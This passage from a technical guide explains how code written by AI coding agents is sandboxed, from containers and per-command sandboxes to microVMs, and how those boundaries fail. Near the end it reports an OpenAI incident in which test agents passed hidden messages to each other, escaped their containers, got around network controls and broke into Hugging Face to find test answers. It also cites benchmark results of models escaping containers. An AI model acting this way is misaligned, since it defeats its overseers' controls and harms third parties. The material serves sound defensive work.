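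Users also grant excess privileges to make an error message go away. Docker's privileged mode restores all of root's capabilities and gives the container access to the host's devices, so the container barely confines the program. It is safer to remove every capability and add back only those the program needs. If it needs one as broad as CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a container is probably the wrong sandbox for it.

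Podala Narasimha gives an example configuration for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The program runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities and can't gain any, and the image's files are read-only. Limits of one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space contain a runaway script. The container holds no credentials for controlling Kubernetes.

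Somebody can still forget one of these settings, especially when starting dozens of containers a day. Kubernetes can enforce some of them with its "restricted" standard, which rejects any container configured with privileged mode, a folder from the host or the host's namespaces. A coding agent that starts its own containers needs a check of this kind, because otherwise the agent, or whoever has misled it, can request a container with weaker settings.

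### Why containers suit generated code

Generated code often needs packages that the user doesn't have. In a container, an agent can install them as root, try different versions and break the installation without affecting the host. Any harmful code in a package runs inside the container, where it can reach only what the user has put there. A separate account without administrator rights restricts this work much more, and chroot offers no safe way to grant those rights.

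Containers are also disposable. A container has no second operating system to boot, so starting one takes little more than starting an ordinary process. A user can therefore create a new container for each task and delete it afterwards. Deleting it removes leftover files and stops any program still running inside, but it can't undo changes to mounted folders or retrieve data the program has already sent. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry data or malicious instructions from one user to the next.

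An image makes runs repeatable, since every container made from it starts with the same files. A publisher may later put different contents under the same image name, so a user who wants exactly the same image each time can refer to it by its digest. This is a long number computed from the contents, and it changes if they change. Installing packages at the start of every run would undo this repeatability, because the package registry may offer a newer or malicious version.

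If the user plans to keep the script, it therefore makes sense to separate installation from use. The user can build the image once, with internet access but without the invoices, and later run the script with the invoices but without access to the package registry. A malicious package could still get into the image, but it couldn't read the invoices during installation, and suitable egress control would stop it from sending them out later.

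A coding agent is harder to handle this way because it may need another package halfway through a task. Its container then has to allow downloads while holding the project's files. The user can put common packages in the image beforehand and give the agent a copy of the project, so that deleting the container discards any damage the agent has done to the copy.

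## How do coding agents restrict a single command?

A container needs its own copy of an agent's tools, but agents on a developer's laptop usually work on the real project, with the tools the developer has already installed. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can therefore restrict commands one at a time. They attach a policy to a command as they start it, and the operating system enforces the policy on that command and every program it starts, but not on the user's other programs.

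### What each mechanism checks

Linux, macOS and OpenBSD (a Unix system whose developers concentrate on security) have different ways to restrict one process.

| Mechanism | System | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Linux | The number and arguments of a system call | At the start of every call |
| Landlock | Linux | The path of a file or the port of a connection | When the program opens or changes a file, or connects |
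| bubblewrap | Linux | Nothing itself, but it builds the file tree and namespaces that the kernel's own checks use | Once, before the command starts |
| Seatbelt | macOS | An operation and its target, against a list of rules | At every operation |
| pledge | OpenBSD | The group a system call belongs to | At every call after the program has made its pledge |
| unveil | OpenBSD | The path of a file | When the program looks up a file name |

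A process that uses seccomp gives the kernel a small filter program, which can allow a system call, make it fail or stop the process. Most programs never use many of the available system calls. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filtering out the unused ones reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach.

A seccomp filter can't control which files a program opens. To open a file, a program passes the kernel a pointer to the file's name in memory, and the filter can't follow pointers. If it could, a program might pass the check with a harmless name and then replace that name before the kernel read it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for sandbox developers.

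Landlock lets any ordinary program restrict its own actions without root. The program first lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing or deleting files. It then adds exceptions for particular folders, and the kernel denies every listed action that has no exception (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Nobody can remove the policy afterwards, but the program can add further restrictions. Its child processes inherit all of the restrictions.

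Landlock's network rules restrict connections by port number, not by website. Nearly all secure websites use port 443, so allowing a script to connect to one of them allows it to connect to the others. Recent versions can also restrict a program's use of Linux capabilities and namespaces. Older kernels lack some of these features. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and keep running, so the same program may have much weaker protection on an older kernel.

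Bubblewrap uses namespaces, as containers do, but needs no image. It builds a temporary file tree from folders already on the computer, makes some of them read-only, and starts the command inside it. Seatbelt keeps the existing file tree and checks each operation against a profile, a list of rules about what the program may read, write and contact.

OpenBSD's pledge and unveil are meant for developers to restrict their own programs. A program might open its settings file, then call pledge to limit itself to the system calls for reading files and producing output. If an attacker later takes over the program and tries to open a network connection, the kernel normally kills the program. With unveil, the program lists the paths it still needs and can no longer see the rest of the file system.

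A harmful script would not restrict itself, so the program that launches it has to impose the limits. On Linux, the launcher can restrict a new process with seccomp or Landlock just before that process runs the untrusted command. On OpenBSD, a pledge lapses by default when a process starts running a different program, so the launcher has to set a separate pledge for the command before starting it.

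### How Claude Code and Codex combine them

Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which a command could otherwise use to control programs outside the sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

These commands can't reach the network directly. On Linux they run in a network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that passes network requests on. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and compares each website's name with a list of allowed sites, which starts empty. Tools that don't use a proxy, including many database clients, can't connect even to an allowed site.

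Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to certain files in the project folder, even though the folder around them is writable. Some of these files are hooks, scripts run automatically by Git, the most common tool for tracking changes to code. Others hold settings that Claude Code loads from the project. If a sandboxed command could edit these files, it could plant an instruction that ran later with the user's full authority.

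Anthropic also offers a separate package, the sandbox runtime, which applies the same mechanisms to any program. On macOS it checks the protected paths at every write, so it covers a project that a command creates during a session. On Linux it lists the protected paths once at launch, so it doesn't protect any created later. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended Linux session has created.

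OpenAI's *Sandbox* page describes three modes for Codex. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the default for local work, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands. The third mode, danger-full-access, removes the sandbox. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going beyond the sandbox's limits.

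Codex turns network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the user turns it on without Codex's proxy, commands can contact any address. Codex recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control, where the user can usually recover earlier versions, and read-only mode for others. In either case, it makes Git's own folder and Codex's settings folder read-only. Commands run under Seatbelt on macOS and under bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, where Codex can fall back on Landlock if bubblewrap doesn't work.

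### One command, from request to refusal

Suppose a user runs Claude Code on Linux in the folder that holds the invoice script. The sandbox is on, and the user has chosen to have sandboxed commands approved automatically. The invoices are in a different folder. The agent decides to test the script, which has a bug that makes it save the totals over an original invoice.

1. The model sends Claude Code a request to run the script as a shell command.
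2. Claude Code compares the text of the command with the user's permission rules. No rule forbids it and it will run in the sandbox, so Claude Code doesn't ask the user.
3. Claude Code starts bubblewrap, which builds a file tree where only the project folder and the temporary folder are writable.
4. Bubblewrap starts a shell inside that tree. The shell starts Python, which inherits the same limits.
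5. The script asks the kernel to open the invoice for writing. The user's account has permission to change the file, but the invoice is in a read-only part of the tree, so the kernel refuses and returns the error "Read-only file system".
6. Python prints the error and stops. Claude Code passes the message to the model, which can fix the script or ask to run it outside the sandbox.

Step 2 checks only the command's text, which looks harmless, while step 5 checks what the script tries to do. If the script had tried to contact an unknown website instead, the request would have reached the proxy, and the command would normally have waited in the sandbox while the user decided whether to allow the request. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes an earlier version, in which a command that needed an unapproved site went back to the ordinary permission process and could then run outside the sandbox.

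### Why Windows needed a different design

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when David Wiesen joined its engineering team in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give the agent full access. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and that OpenAI rejected three existing features.

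- AppContainer isolates an app that can state in advance what it needs. A coding agent runs shells, Git, Python and whatever else the task turns out to require.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It offers strong isolation, but Codex needs to work on the user's real project with the user's own tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels rank programs and files as low, medium or high, and a program can't write to anything above its own level. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and marked the project folder as low. But then every other low-integrity program on the computer could have written to the project too.

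OpenAI's first prototype relied on security identifiers, or SIDs, which Windows uses to name users and groups in access control lists. An administrator or a program can create a SID that belongs to no user or group. Codex created one called "sandbox-write" and gave it permission to change the project folder, except for a few protected subfolders such as Git's.

Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token is the record of identity and privileges that Windows attaches to a process. With this kind of token, Windows allows a write only if the user's account and at least one SID on a short list inside the token both have permission. The list included sandbox-write, which had no permission on the user's photographs, so a script could change the project but not the photographs. The made-up SID solves the problem that Miller and colleagues identified, since it lets an access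 control list distinguish one program from the user's others.

The prototype ran without administrator rights, so it couldn't use Windows Firewall. Instead, Codex changed settings that network tools usually follow, so that their traffic went to a dead address. Many ordinary tools then failed to connect, as intended. A program that ignored the settings and opened its own connection could still reach the internet, and Wiesen calls the protection only "advisory".

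Administrator rights alone would not have solved this. The agent's commands needed a separate account because the firewall had no other suitable way to pick them out. It can't match a made-up SID in a token, a rule for the user's account would have cut off the user as well, and a rule for Python would have blocked all the user's Python programs.

The redesigned sandbox asks for administrator approval once, during setup, and creates two local accounts. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from CodexSandboxOffline but not from CodexSandboxOnline. Codex encrypts the passwords for both accounts and stores them where neither account can read them. Windows wouldn't reliably let Codex, running as the user, start a restricted process under another account, so OpenAI added a helper program:

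1. Codex starts the helper under one of the two sandbox accounts.
2. The helper creates a write-restricted version of its own token.
3. The helper uses that token to start the command the model asked for.
4. Windows checks the command's writes against the token, and the firewall checks its connections against the account.

OpenAI's *Windows* page calls this the "elevated" sandbox and recommends it over the prototype's "unelevated" design. Codex still falls back to the unelevated design when a company's policy blocks the elevated setup, and users who see the fallback notice should assume that the network restriction is weak.

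Codex may also warn that some folders are writable by "Everyone", a built-in Windows group. The list in the restricted token includes Everyone, so a write to one of these folders passes the second check even though nobody gave sandbox-write access to the folder. The user has to correct the folder's permissions to prevent this.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft has since begun to build similar protection into Windows. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers in June. A developer writes one policy covering files, network access and the screen, and Windows applies it through a choice of isolation methods.

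Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own session. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents because it is fast, and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent already uses it. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session under its own account, with its own desktop and clipboard. This prevents the agent from imitating a window on the user's screen or sending false keystrokes to one, which helps meet Weng's condition that an agent must not be able to draw or answer its own approval prompts.

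The separate account also makes it easier to tell from logs who did what. If an agent runs under Alice's account, a log of deleted files lists her account whether she or the agent deleted them. In an isolated session, Windows attributes everything the agent does to the agent's own identity, which can be local or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. Codex's sandbox accounts should allow a similar distinction, although OpenAI created them for the firewall. Neither arrangement helps when a command runs outside the sandbox under the user's account.

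Microsoft warned in the preview's documentation that some generated policies allowed too much and that nobody should yet treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. On Windows, the preview also couldn't deny access to particular paths or filter connections by website.

### A policy for the invoice script

Codex has a newer system of permission profiles, which was still in beta in the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Permissions* page. A profile combines rules for files and websites, and more specific rules override broader ones. The profile below would suit the invoice script, where "rates.example" stands for the exchange-rate site. The notes after the # signs give the harm each line blocks.

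```toml
default_permissions = "invoices"

[permissions.invoices.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"           # reading login keys and private documents
":minimal" = "read"        # altering the system's own tools
"~/invoice-tool" = "read"  # rewriting the script itself
"~/Invoices" = "read"      # overwriting or deleting the originals
"~/Totals" = "write"       # no harm blocked: the script may write here

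[permissions.invoices.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.invoices.network.domains]
"rates.example" = "allow"  # sending data to any other website
```

The line for ":minimal" gives access to the system folders that common tools need. If the user has installed Python somewhere else, the script won't start until the profile includes that folder too. The profile makes a whole folder writable because many programs save a spreadsheet by creating a temporary file and renaming it. The script could delete anything in that folder, so the user should keep other files elsewhere.

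The profile has no rules against some harms. The script could still miscalculate the totals, include invoice details in its requests to the exchange-rate site, or use all the computer's memory unless a control group limits its use.

The profile works for both a command that the agent runs immediately and a script that the user keeps. Codex's sandbox-testing command runs any program under a named profile. The user could use it to run the script every month without involving a model.

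### Reading almost everything

By default, both products restrict what a command can change much more than what it can read. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to list these files themselves or turn on a setting that blocks reading outside the project.

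Codex also lets commands read files almost anywhere. On Windows, the separate accounts normally couldn't read the user's home folder, but OpenAI's setup program gives them access because, Wiesen explains, even simple file reads would otherwise fail in many situations. The access is convenient for developers, whose tools read settings and libraries from many places, but it gives up much of the secrecy that a separate account could provide.

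Blocking the network reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A command's output goes back to the agent, and Anthropic says that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. A secret that a command prints may therefore leave the computer even if the command has no network access.

### Tools outside the shell

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Permission rules control the agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages. If a user adds a key file to the sandbox's list of unreadable files, a shell command can't open it, but the built-in reading tool still can unless a permission rule also forbids it. The sandbox's list of allowed websites doesn't limit the web-fetching tool either.

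Extensions can have even more access. Many users connect local MCP servers, programs that give a model extra tools, and these run with the user's full authority. Codex's permission profiles don't cover MCP servers or connected apps, which have separate controls.

For this reason, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside the sandbox runtime, a container, or a virtual machine, so that the built-in tools and local extensions come under the same limits as the shell. The drawback is that the outer policy has to let Claude Code reach Anthropic's servers and write to its own settings folder.

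### When the sandbox is off

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default mode. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, so users who hadn't turned it on relied on approval prompts or auto mode. Claude Code also has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows, although Anthropic had earlier listed one as planned. Windows users can use the sandbox by running Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux system that comes with Windows.

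Even with its sandbox turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed if bubblewrap is missing. A fail-safe setting makes it exit instead. On macOS, Codex does not run a command if the system can't enforce the selected policy.

Recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, block bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs. Anthropic tells users to exempt only bubblewrap, whereas OpenAI tells them to lift the restriction for every program on the computer. Anthropic's fix seems better, because a program that can create user namespaces can attack more of the kernel.

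A user can check the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in a folder it shouldn't be able to change. Typing the command into Claude Code by hand usually doesn't test the sandbox, because commands the user types there normally run outside it.

### Who can grant exceptions

The kernel enforces the policy on a sandboxed command, but the agent program, which runs outside the sandbox, decides which commands to sandbox. When a command fails, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. Depending on the mode, Claude Code then asks the user, asks a second model or refuses. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the command runs unsandboxed without approval. The evidence on approval fatigue applies to these requests too, although the sandbox should make them rarer than ordinary prompts.

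A permission rule can have the same effect without the user noticing. Suppose a user allows every command that begins with "curl", a tool for downloading files, to run without a prompt. That rule also approves rerunning a curl command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, so the proxy's list of websites no longer limits it. Users can turn off retries outside the sandbox.

Docker and most database clients don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and some common Git operations fail there on macOS. A user can exclude such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full authority. If the agent can edit a file that the excluded tool takes instructions from, the agent can use the tool to act outside the sandbox. If allowing access to one more folder or website is enough to make the tool work, that is safer than excluding it.

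When an action needs an exception to its limits, OpenAI's Codex can send the approval request to a reviewing model instead of the user. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, so it won't catch a harmful command that stays inside the limits.

Downloaded projects can also contain settings that weaken the sandbox. Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project could turn retries outside the sandbox back on even if the user had turned them off. The user's setting now takes priority. Companies can also impose settings that a project can't loosen, but developers can still exclude tools from the sandbox in their personal settings.

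## When is a virtual machine needed?

Containers and the per-command sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex rely on the host's kernel to confine a program, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat them. A virtual machine gives the program its own kernel. It behaves like a separate computer, with memory, a disk and a network connection supplied by software on the host. Engineers call the system inside it the guest. The second kernel adds a barrier, but few accidental errors would ever reach it, and a virtual machine uses more memory, starts more slowly and is another system to keep up to date.

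### How hardware virtualisation works

Modern processors have a special mode for running guests. A guest's kernel runs with the privileges a kernel normally has, but in this mode they apply only to the guest. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM controls the mode. A monitor, which is an ordinary program on the host such as QEMU or Firecracker, supplies the virtual devices. KVM and the monitor together form a hypervisor. Suppose the invoice script runs in a guest and reads an invoice from the guest's disk:

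1. The monitor asks KVM to create a virtual machine and sets aside some of the host's memory for it.
2. KVM switches the processor into guest mode. The guest's kernel and programs then run directly on the processor, mostly at full speed.
3. The script asks to open the invoice. This system call goes to the guest's kernel, which makes the usual permission check. The host's kernel takes no part in it.
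4. The guest's kernel needs data from its disk, so it signals the virtual disk. The processor traps this operation, which means that it stops the guest and returns control to KVM.
5. KVM passes the request to the monitor. The monitor finds the data in a large file on the host that serves as the guest's disk, and copies it into the guest's memory.
6. KVM restarts the guest, and the script receives the invoice.

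The processor also translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that only the host can change. The guest's kernel can rearrange its own memory freely, but it has no address for anything in the host's memory.

A flaw in the guest's kernel gives a harmful program control of only the guest. To reach the host, the program needs a flaw in KVM, in the processor or in one of the monitor's virtual devices. A flaw in KVM is the most serious, because KVM is part of the host's kernel. A flaw in the monitor gives an attacker only the monitor's authority, which a careful design keeps small. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found in *AI Code Sandboxes* that a seccomp filter limits the Firecracker monitor to 55 system calls. An attacker who took over Firecracker would probably still need a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that those calls can reach.

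### Full machines, microVMs, gVisor and WebAssembly

A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer and can run an entire desktop system. A microVM leaves out most of the virtual devices, so it starts faster and gives an attacker fewer devices to attack. Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs on two of its cloud services (Prasakis, *SideKernel*, 2026). Kata Containers puts each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine, so users can keep their container images and still get a separate kernel.

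gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host without creating a virtual computer. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. Docker explains that the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own version of Linux's file systems, networking and memory management. If it needs the host's kernel, for example to read from a real disk, it makes a restricted call of its own. The detour slows down work that makes many system calls, as Podala Narasimha notes. The Sentry also lacks some Linux features, so a few programs don't run. The missing features have an advantage, since an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a feature that isn't there.

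WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers first used to run code from websites. A runtime translates the instructions for the processor and confines the program to its own block of memory. The program can't make system calls. It can only call functions that the runtime gives it, such as one for reading a particular folder, so these functions are much like Hardy's capabilities. The runtime enforces these limits, so a flaw in it lets the program act with whatever authority the runtime has on the host. The main obstacle is compatibility. To run the invoice script, the user would need WebAssembly builds of Python and every package the script uses, and many packages don't have one. A coding agent that has to start compilers and other programs could do very little in WebAssembly.

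| Option | What separates the code from the host's kernel | Start-up | What it can run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container, for comparison | Checks in the shared kernel | About 90 ms (Daytona) | Most Linux programs | Very little |
| gVisor | A second kernel running as an ordinary program | No guest system to boot | Most Linux programs, apart from those that need missing features | Slower system calls |
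| MicroVM | The guest's kernel, the processor's guest mode and a small monitor | About 150 ms (E2B, using Firecracker) | Most Linux programs | Memory for each guest, and a second kernel to update |
| Full virtual machine | The same, with a larger monitor | A complete system has to boot | Whole operating systems, including desktops | The most memory, disk space and upkeep |
| WebAssembly runtime | Checks that the runtime applies to the program | No system to boot | Programs built for WebAssembly | Adapting the program |

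The two start-up times come from *Your AI agent will run untrusted code*, an undated post by the security vendor Pillar Security. The gap of 60 milliseconds makes no difference to someone who runs a script once a month. It could matter to a service that creates thousands of sandboxes an hour, but Podala Narasimha points out that such a service can keep a pool of sandboxes already started. An agent can also use one microVM for a whole session.

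Memory may be the bigger constraint on a laptop. In the three microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, a guest with default settings had about 0.5 to 19 gigabytes of memory.

### claude.ai and Claude Cowork

Anthropic uses different boundaries in different products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last only for the session, and the code can't reach the user's computer. Anthropic designed this arrangement to protect its own systems and keep customers' code separate.

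Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work that runs on the user's computer. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to be able to judge a shell command in an approval prompt, so it wanted a limit on the agent that didn't depend on their judgement. The first version ran entirely inside a full virtual machine, built with the virtualisation software that comes with macOS and Windows. The guest runs Linux and can access only two folders on the host, the one the user has chosen and one containing Claude's settings.

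At first the agent loop, the program that sends text to the model and carries out its requests, also ran in the guest. No program outside the guest could exempt a command from isolation, whereas Claude Code can exempt a command that fails in its sandbox. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the guest.

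Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections that the code can use. This is true of the generated code, but Anthropic also moved local MCP servers onto the host, outside the virtual machine's limits. The servers had been hard to audit in the guest, updates to the virtual machine tended to break them, and some needed to work with other programs on the host. If an injected instruction causes the model to misuse a server on the host, the virtual machine offers no protection. Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which local servers to allow.

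Code can also harm the host through the shared folder. Cowork can make the folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The third setting would stop the invoice script from deleting an original invoice, but presumably not from replacing its contents with nonsense. A link in the folder can point to a file elsewhere on the computer, so Cowork must work out where the link leads before it checks whether access is allowed.

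The virtual machine had an unexpected drawback for companies that evaluated Cowork, many of which use security software that watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software could see the virtual machine as one running program but couldn't see what happened inside it, because the isolation that confined Claude also blocked the monitoring. Administrators can now collect logs of what happened in the virtual machine, but only afterwards, and Anthropic accepts that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

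### Administrator rights in a disposable guest

*Coding Agents in KVM*, which Yutaka Nagashima presented in November 2026, describes KVM-Agent, a free tool designed around the needs of programmers. The tool creates a full Ubuntu guest and lets the agent use root there without a password, but only the user can administer the host. The agent can install compilers and repair packages, and if it ruins the whole system, the user can delete the guest and make a new one.

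The design assumes that the agent, or someone who has misled it, may take complete control of the guest. Any limit that has to survive this must be outside the guest. For example, the guest's firewall blocks connections to other devices on the local network by default, but root in the guest can switch it off. A user who wants a reliable block has to set it up on the host. Root can also change the guest's logs, so they help diagnose faults but aren't dependable evidence of what the agent did.

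KVM-Agent shares no host folders or physical devices with the guest. The agent works on its own copy of a project, and files the user retrieves go into quarantine on the host first. This is safer than Cowork's shared folder, where a mistake immediately changes the user's real files, but it takes more effort. Nagashima did keep a shared clipboard for convenience, so the guest may be able to read a password the user copies on the host.

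Everything inside the guest remains exposed, including the project's code. Nagashima recommends using a separate guest for each project, although KVM-Agent doesn't enforce this. Each guest also needs memory, disk space and updates. A spare computer would avoid the risk of an escape from guest to host, but the user would have to repair or reinstall it from outside after an attack. It also wouldn't restrict network access or protect passwords stored on it.

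### Flaws in the boundary

A sandbox can fail because its boundary has a flaw, such as a bug in a virtual disk. It can also fail when the boundary works correctly, if somebody has set up the sandbox badly or connected it to an insecure service.

Weak containers give little protection against the best models. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested models in containers with 18 deliberately introduced weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview exploited every one at least once in five attempts. The benchmark did not cover escapes from virtual machines.

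Andronchik and Lokhmakov provide some evidence on the other boundaries. They installed five sandbox products for AI agents on one server with default settings and measured how much of the host each one exposed. They also counted the published flaws in each product's engine, the software that does the isolating. The table gives their results as of May 2026.

| Engine and product | Kind | Different host system calls used in the heavier test | Checks that revealed details of the host, out of 28 | Published flaws that could allow an escape, in two years | Age of the engine version |
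|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor in Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| Firecracker in self-hosted E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| libkrun in Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | None published | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 41 | 2 | 0 | Current |
| runc in Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 | Current |

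The container used the widest range of host system calls and revealed the most about the host, while the microVMs did best on both measures. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws over the same two years, and a container exposes the host to any of these that an ordinary program can reach.

The counts of escape flaws are too small to rank the engines, and they also depend on how hard people have looked. libkrun had no published flaws, but its developers had not documented any fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. gVisor had a continuous public fuzzing programme, so its record is more reassuring.

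All three flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor became public in 2026. Nobody had published a complete takeover of the host using either Firecracker flaw, but according to the Cloud Hypervisor notice, an attacker could turn its flaw into a full escape. Virtual machines are a strong barrier, but it is getting harder to assume that nobody will find a way through, especially now that models are good at finding vulnerabilities.

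### Errors in setting it up

A fix in the engine helps only once the product adopts it. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc released nearly every fix on the day they announced the flaw, but they coordinate the two events, so the timing is weak evidence of how quickly they worked. Arrakis, however, kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor while 12 newer ones came out, two of which fixed serious flaws. The default Firecracker version for self-hosted E2B still had one of the possible escape flaws at least 44 days after the fix came out. The version in E2B's cloud service wasn't public.

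Daytona, meanwhile, had an up-to-date container engine. Someone who chose Arrakis then for its stronger kind of boundary would have had a known vulnerability in that boundary. The products may have caught up since May, so users should check which engine version they have and how often the product updates it.

Other problems came from the products' default settings rather than faults in the engines. Daytona ran its containers in Docker's privileged mode, and operators could change this only by editing Daytona's source code. Arrakis allowed ordinary programs in the guest to use KVM, which gave an attacker more kernel code to probe.

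Shared services can also undermine a boundary, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with its usual safeguards switched off. The tests ran in containers that had no direct internet access and could install packages only through an internal service, which fetched them from public registries. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

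OpenAI's later technical report describes several separate failures. The containers shared one set of credentials for the package service, and agents in different containers had been using the service to leave messages for one another since May. On 8 July, agents exploited an unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. The next day, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine that held their container. One tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent bypassed them through the package service too.

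The agents were looking for the answers to their tests and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might have them. They used passwords and keys that other people had exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories.

The container boundary failed here, but agents could get online without leaving their containers. Lampson's rule lets a confined program call a trusted one. OpenAI had to trust the package service to keep the agents offline, but the service wasn't trustworthy.

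In response, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in that environment, removed the package service and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections. It has since added a second layer of network controls that doesn't depend on the sandbox. The network changes were as important as the microVMs, because agents inside a microVM could still have reached the internet through the same package service.

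Anthropic reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, but a proxy it wrote itself let files leave through a permitted connection. Both companies are describing their own systems, and neither account would include an escape that went undetected. Still, attackers and defenders have studied widely used boundaries for years, so a team with limited time for security review should probably spend it on the parts it has built or connected itself.

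### How many people use a sandbox

Many developers use no sandbox, according to a survey that Prasakis ran before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one.

Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a course at Georgia Tech, and treats their answers as anecdotal. A third of them worked in security, so sandbox use may be lower among ordinary developers. But 26 respondents used Codex, which applies a sandbox by default, so some may have had one without knowing it.

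Among those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users most often complained about network connections, having to set up their tools again and sharing files with the host. All three problems follow from isolation, because a sandbox without the user's tools, files or connections is safe but not very useful.

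SideKernel is meant to remove this friction. It automatically opens the current folder in a microVM, and a proxy on the host adds Claude's login details to requests so they needn't be kept in the guest. The agent can still damage anything in the open folder. Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM products on 23 features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes had 19 each, and the other three had 12. Prasakis built one of the products and chose the features, and checked only whether each feature existed, not how well it worked or how secure it was.

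Developers choosing a sandbox must choose a kind of boundary as well as a product. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a November comparison for Kudelski Security, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox run agents in microVMs. On Linux, nono uses Landlock (Help Net Security, *Nono*, 2026), so it shares the host's kernel. OpenShell combines Docker with Landlock and seccomp, according to NVIDIA, which makes OpenShell and recommends it in *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026).

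The kind of boundary a product uses doesn't determine how much an agent can do inside it. Help Net Security points out that an agent in a microVM still has every key it was given.

### Choosing by threat

A container or a per-command sandbox is normally enough to protect against accidents, since a read-only folder protects the invoices as well in a container as in a virtual machine. A virtual machine is still convenient if the agent needs to administer a whole system, as in KVM-Agent, or if the user can't judge requests for exceptions, as in Cowork.

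Injected instructions usually work by misusing access that the agent already has, so the first step is to put the whole agent, including its built-in tools and extensions, inside one boundary, with no option for it to request access outside. An ordinary container can do this. But the agent may also follow an injected instruction to download and run an attacker's program, which might exploit a known kernel flaw. If an agent regularly reads web pages or files from strangers, gVisor or a microVM is worth the modest extra overhead.

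A capable adversary could be a skilled attacker who has written a malicious package. It could also be a model with strong hacking skills that is trying too hard to finish its task, as at OpenAI. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with container restrictions inside it. The user should also:

- keep the hypervisor and both kernels up to date
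- copy files in and out instead of sharing a writable folder
- enforce network limits outside the guest
- treat every service the guest can reach as part of the boundary.

If someone has to run a program they already suspect is malicious, a spare computer with no network connection and nothing valuable on it is safer than a virtual machine on their everyday laptop.

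## What files, credentials and network access should the code get?

A virtual machine keeps a harmful program away from the host, but it doesn't protect what the user has put inside it. Suppose the invoice script runs in a flawless microVM, but the user has also given it a cloud password and an open internet connection. The script can send the password and the invoices to a stranger without escaping the microVM. Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells microVM sandboxes, concedes this in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, where Tuttle (2026) writes that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences".

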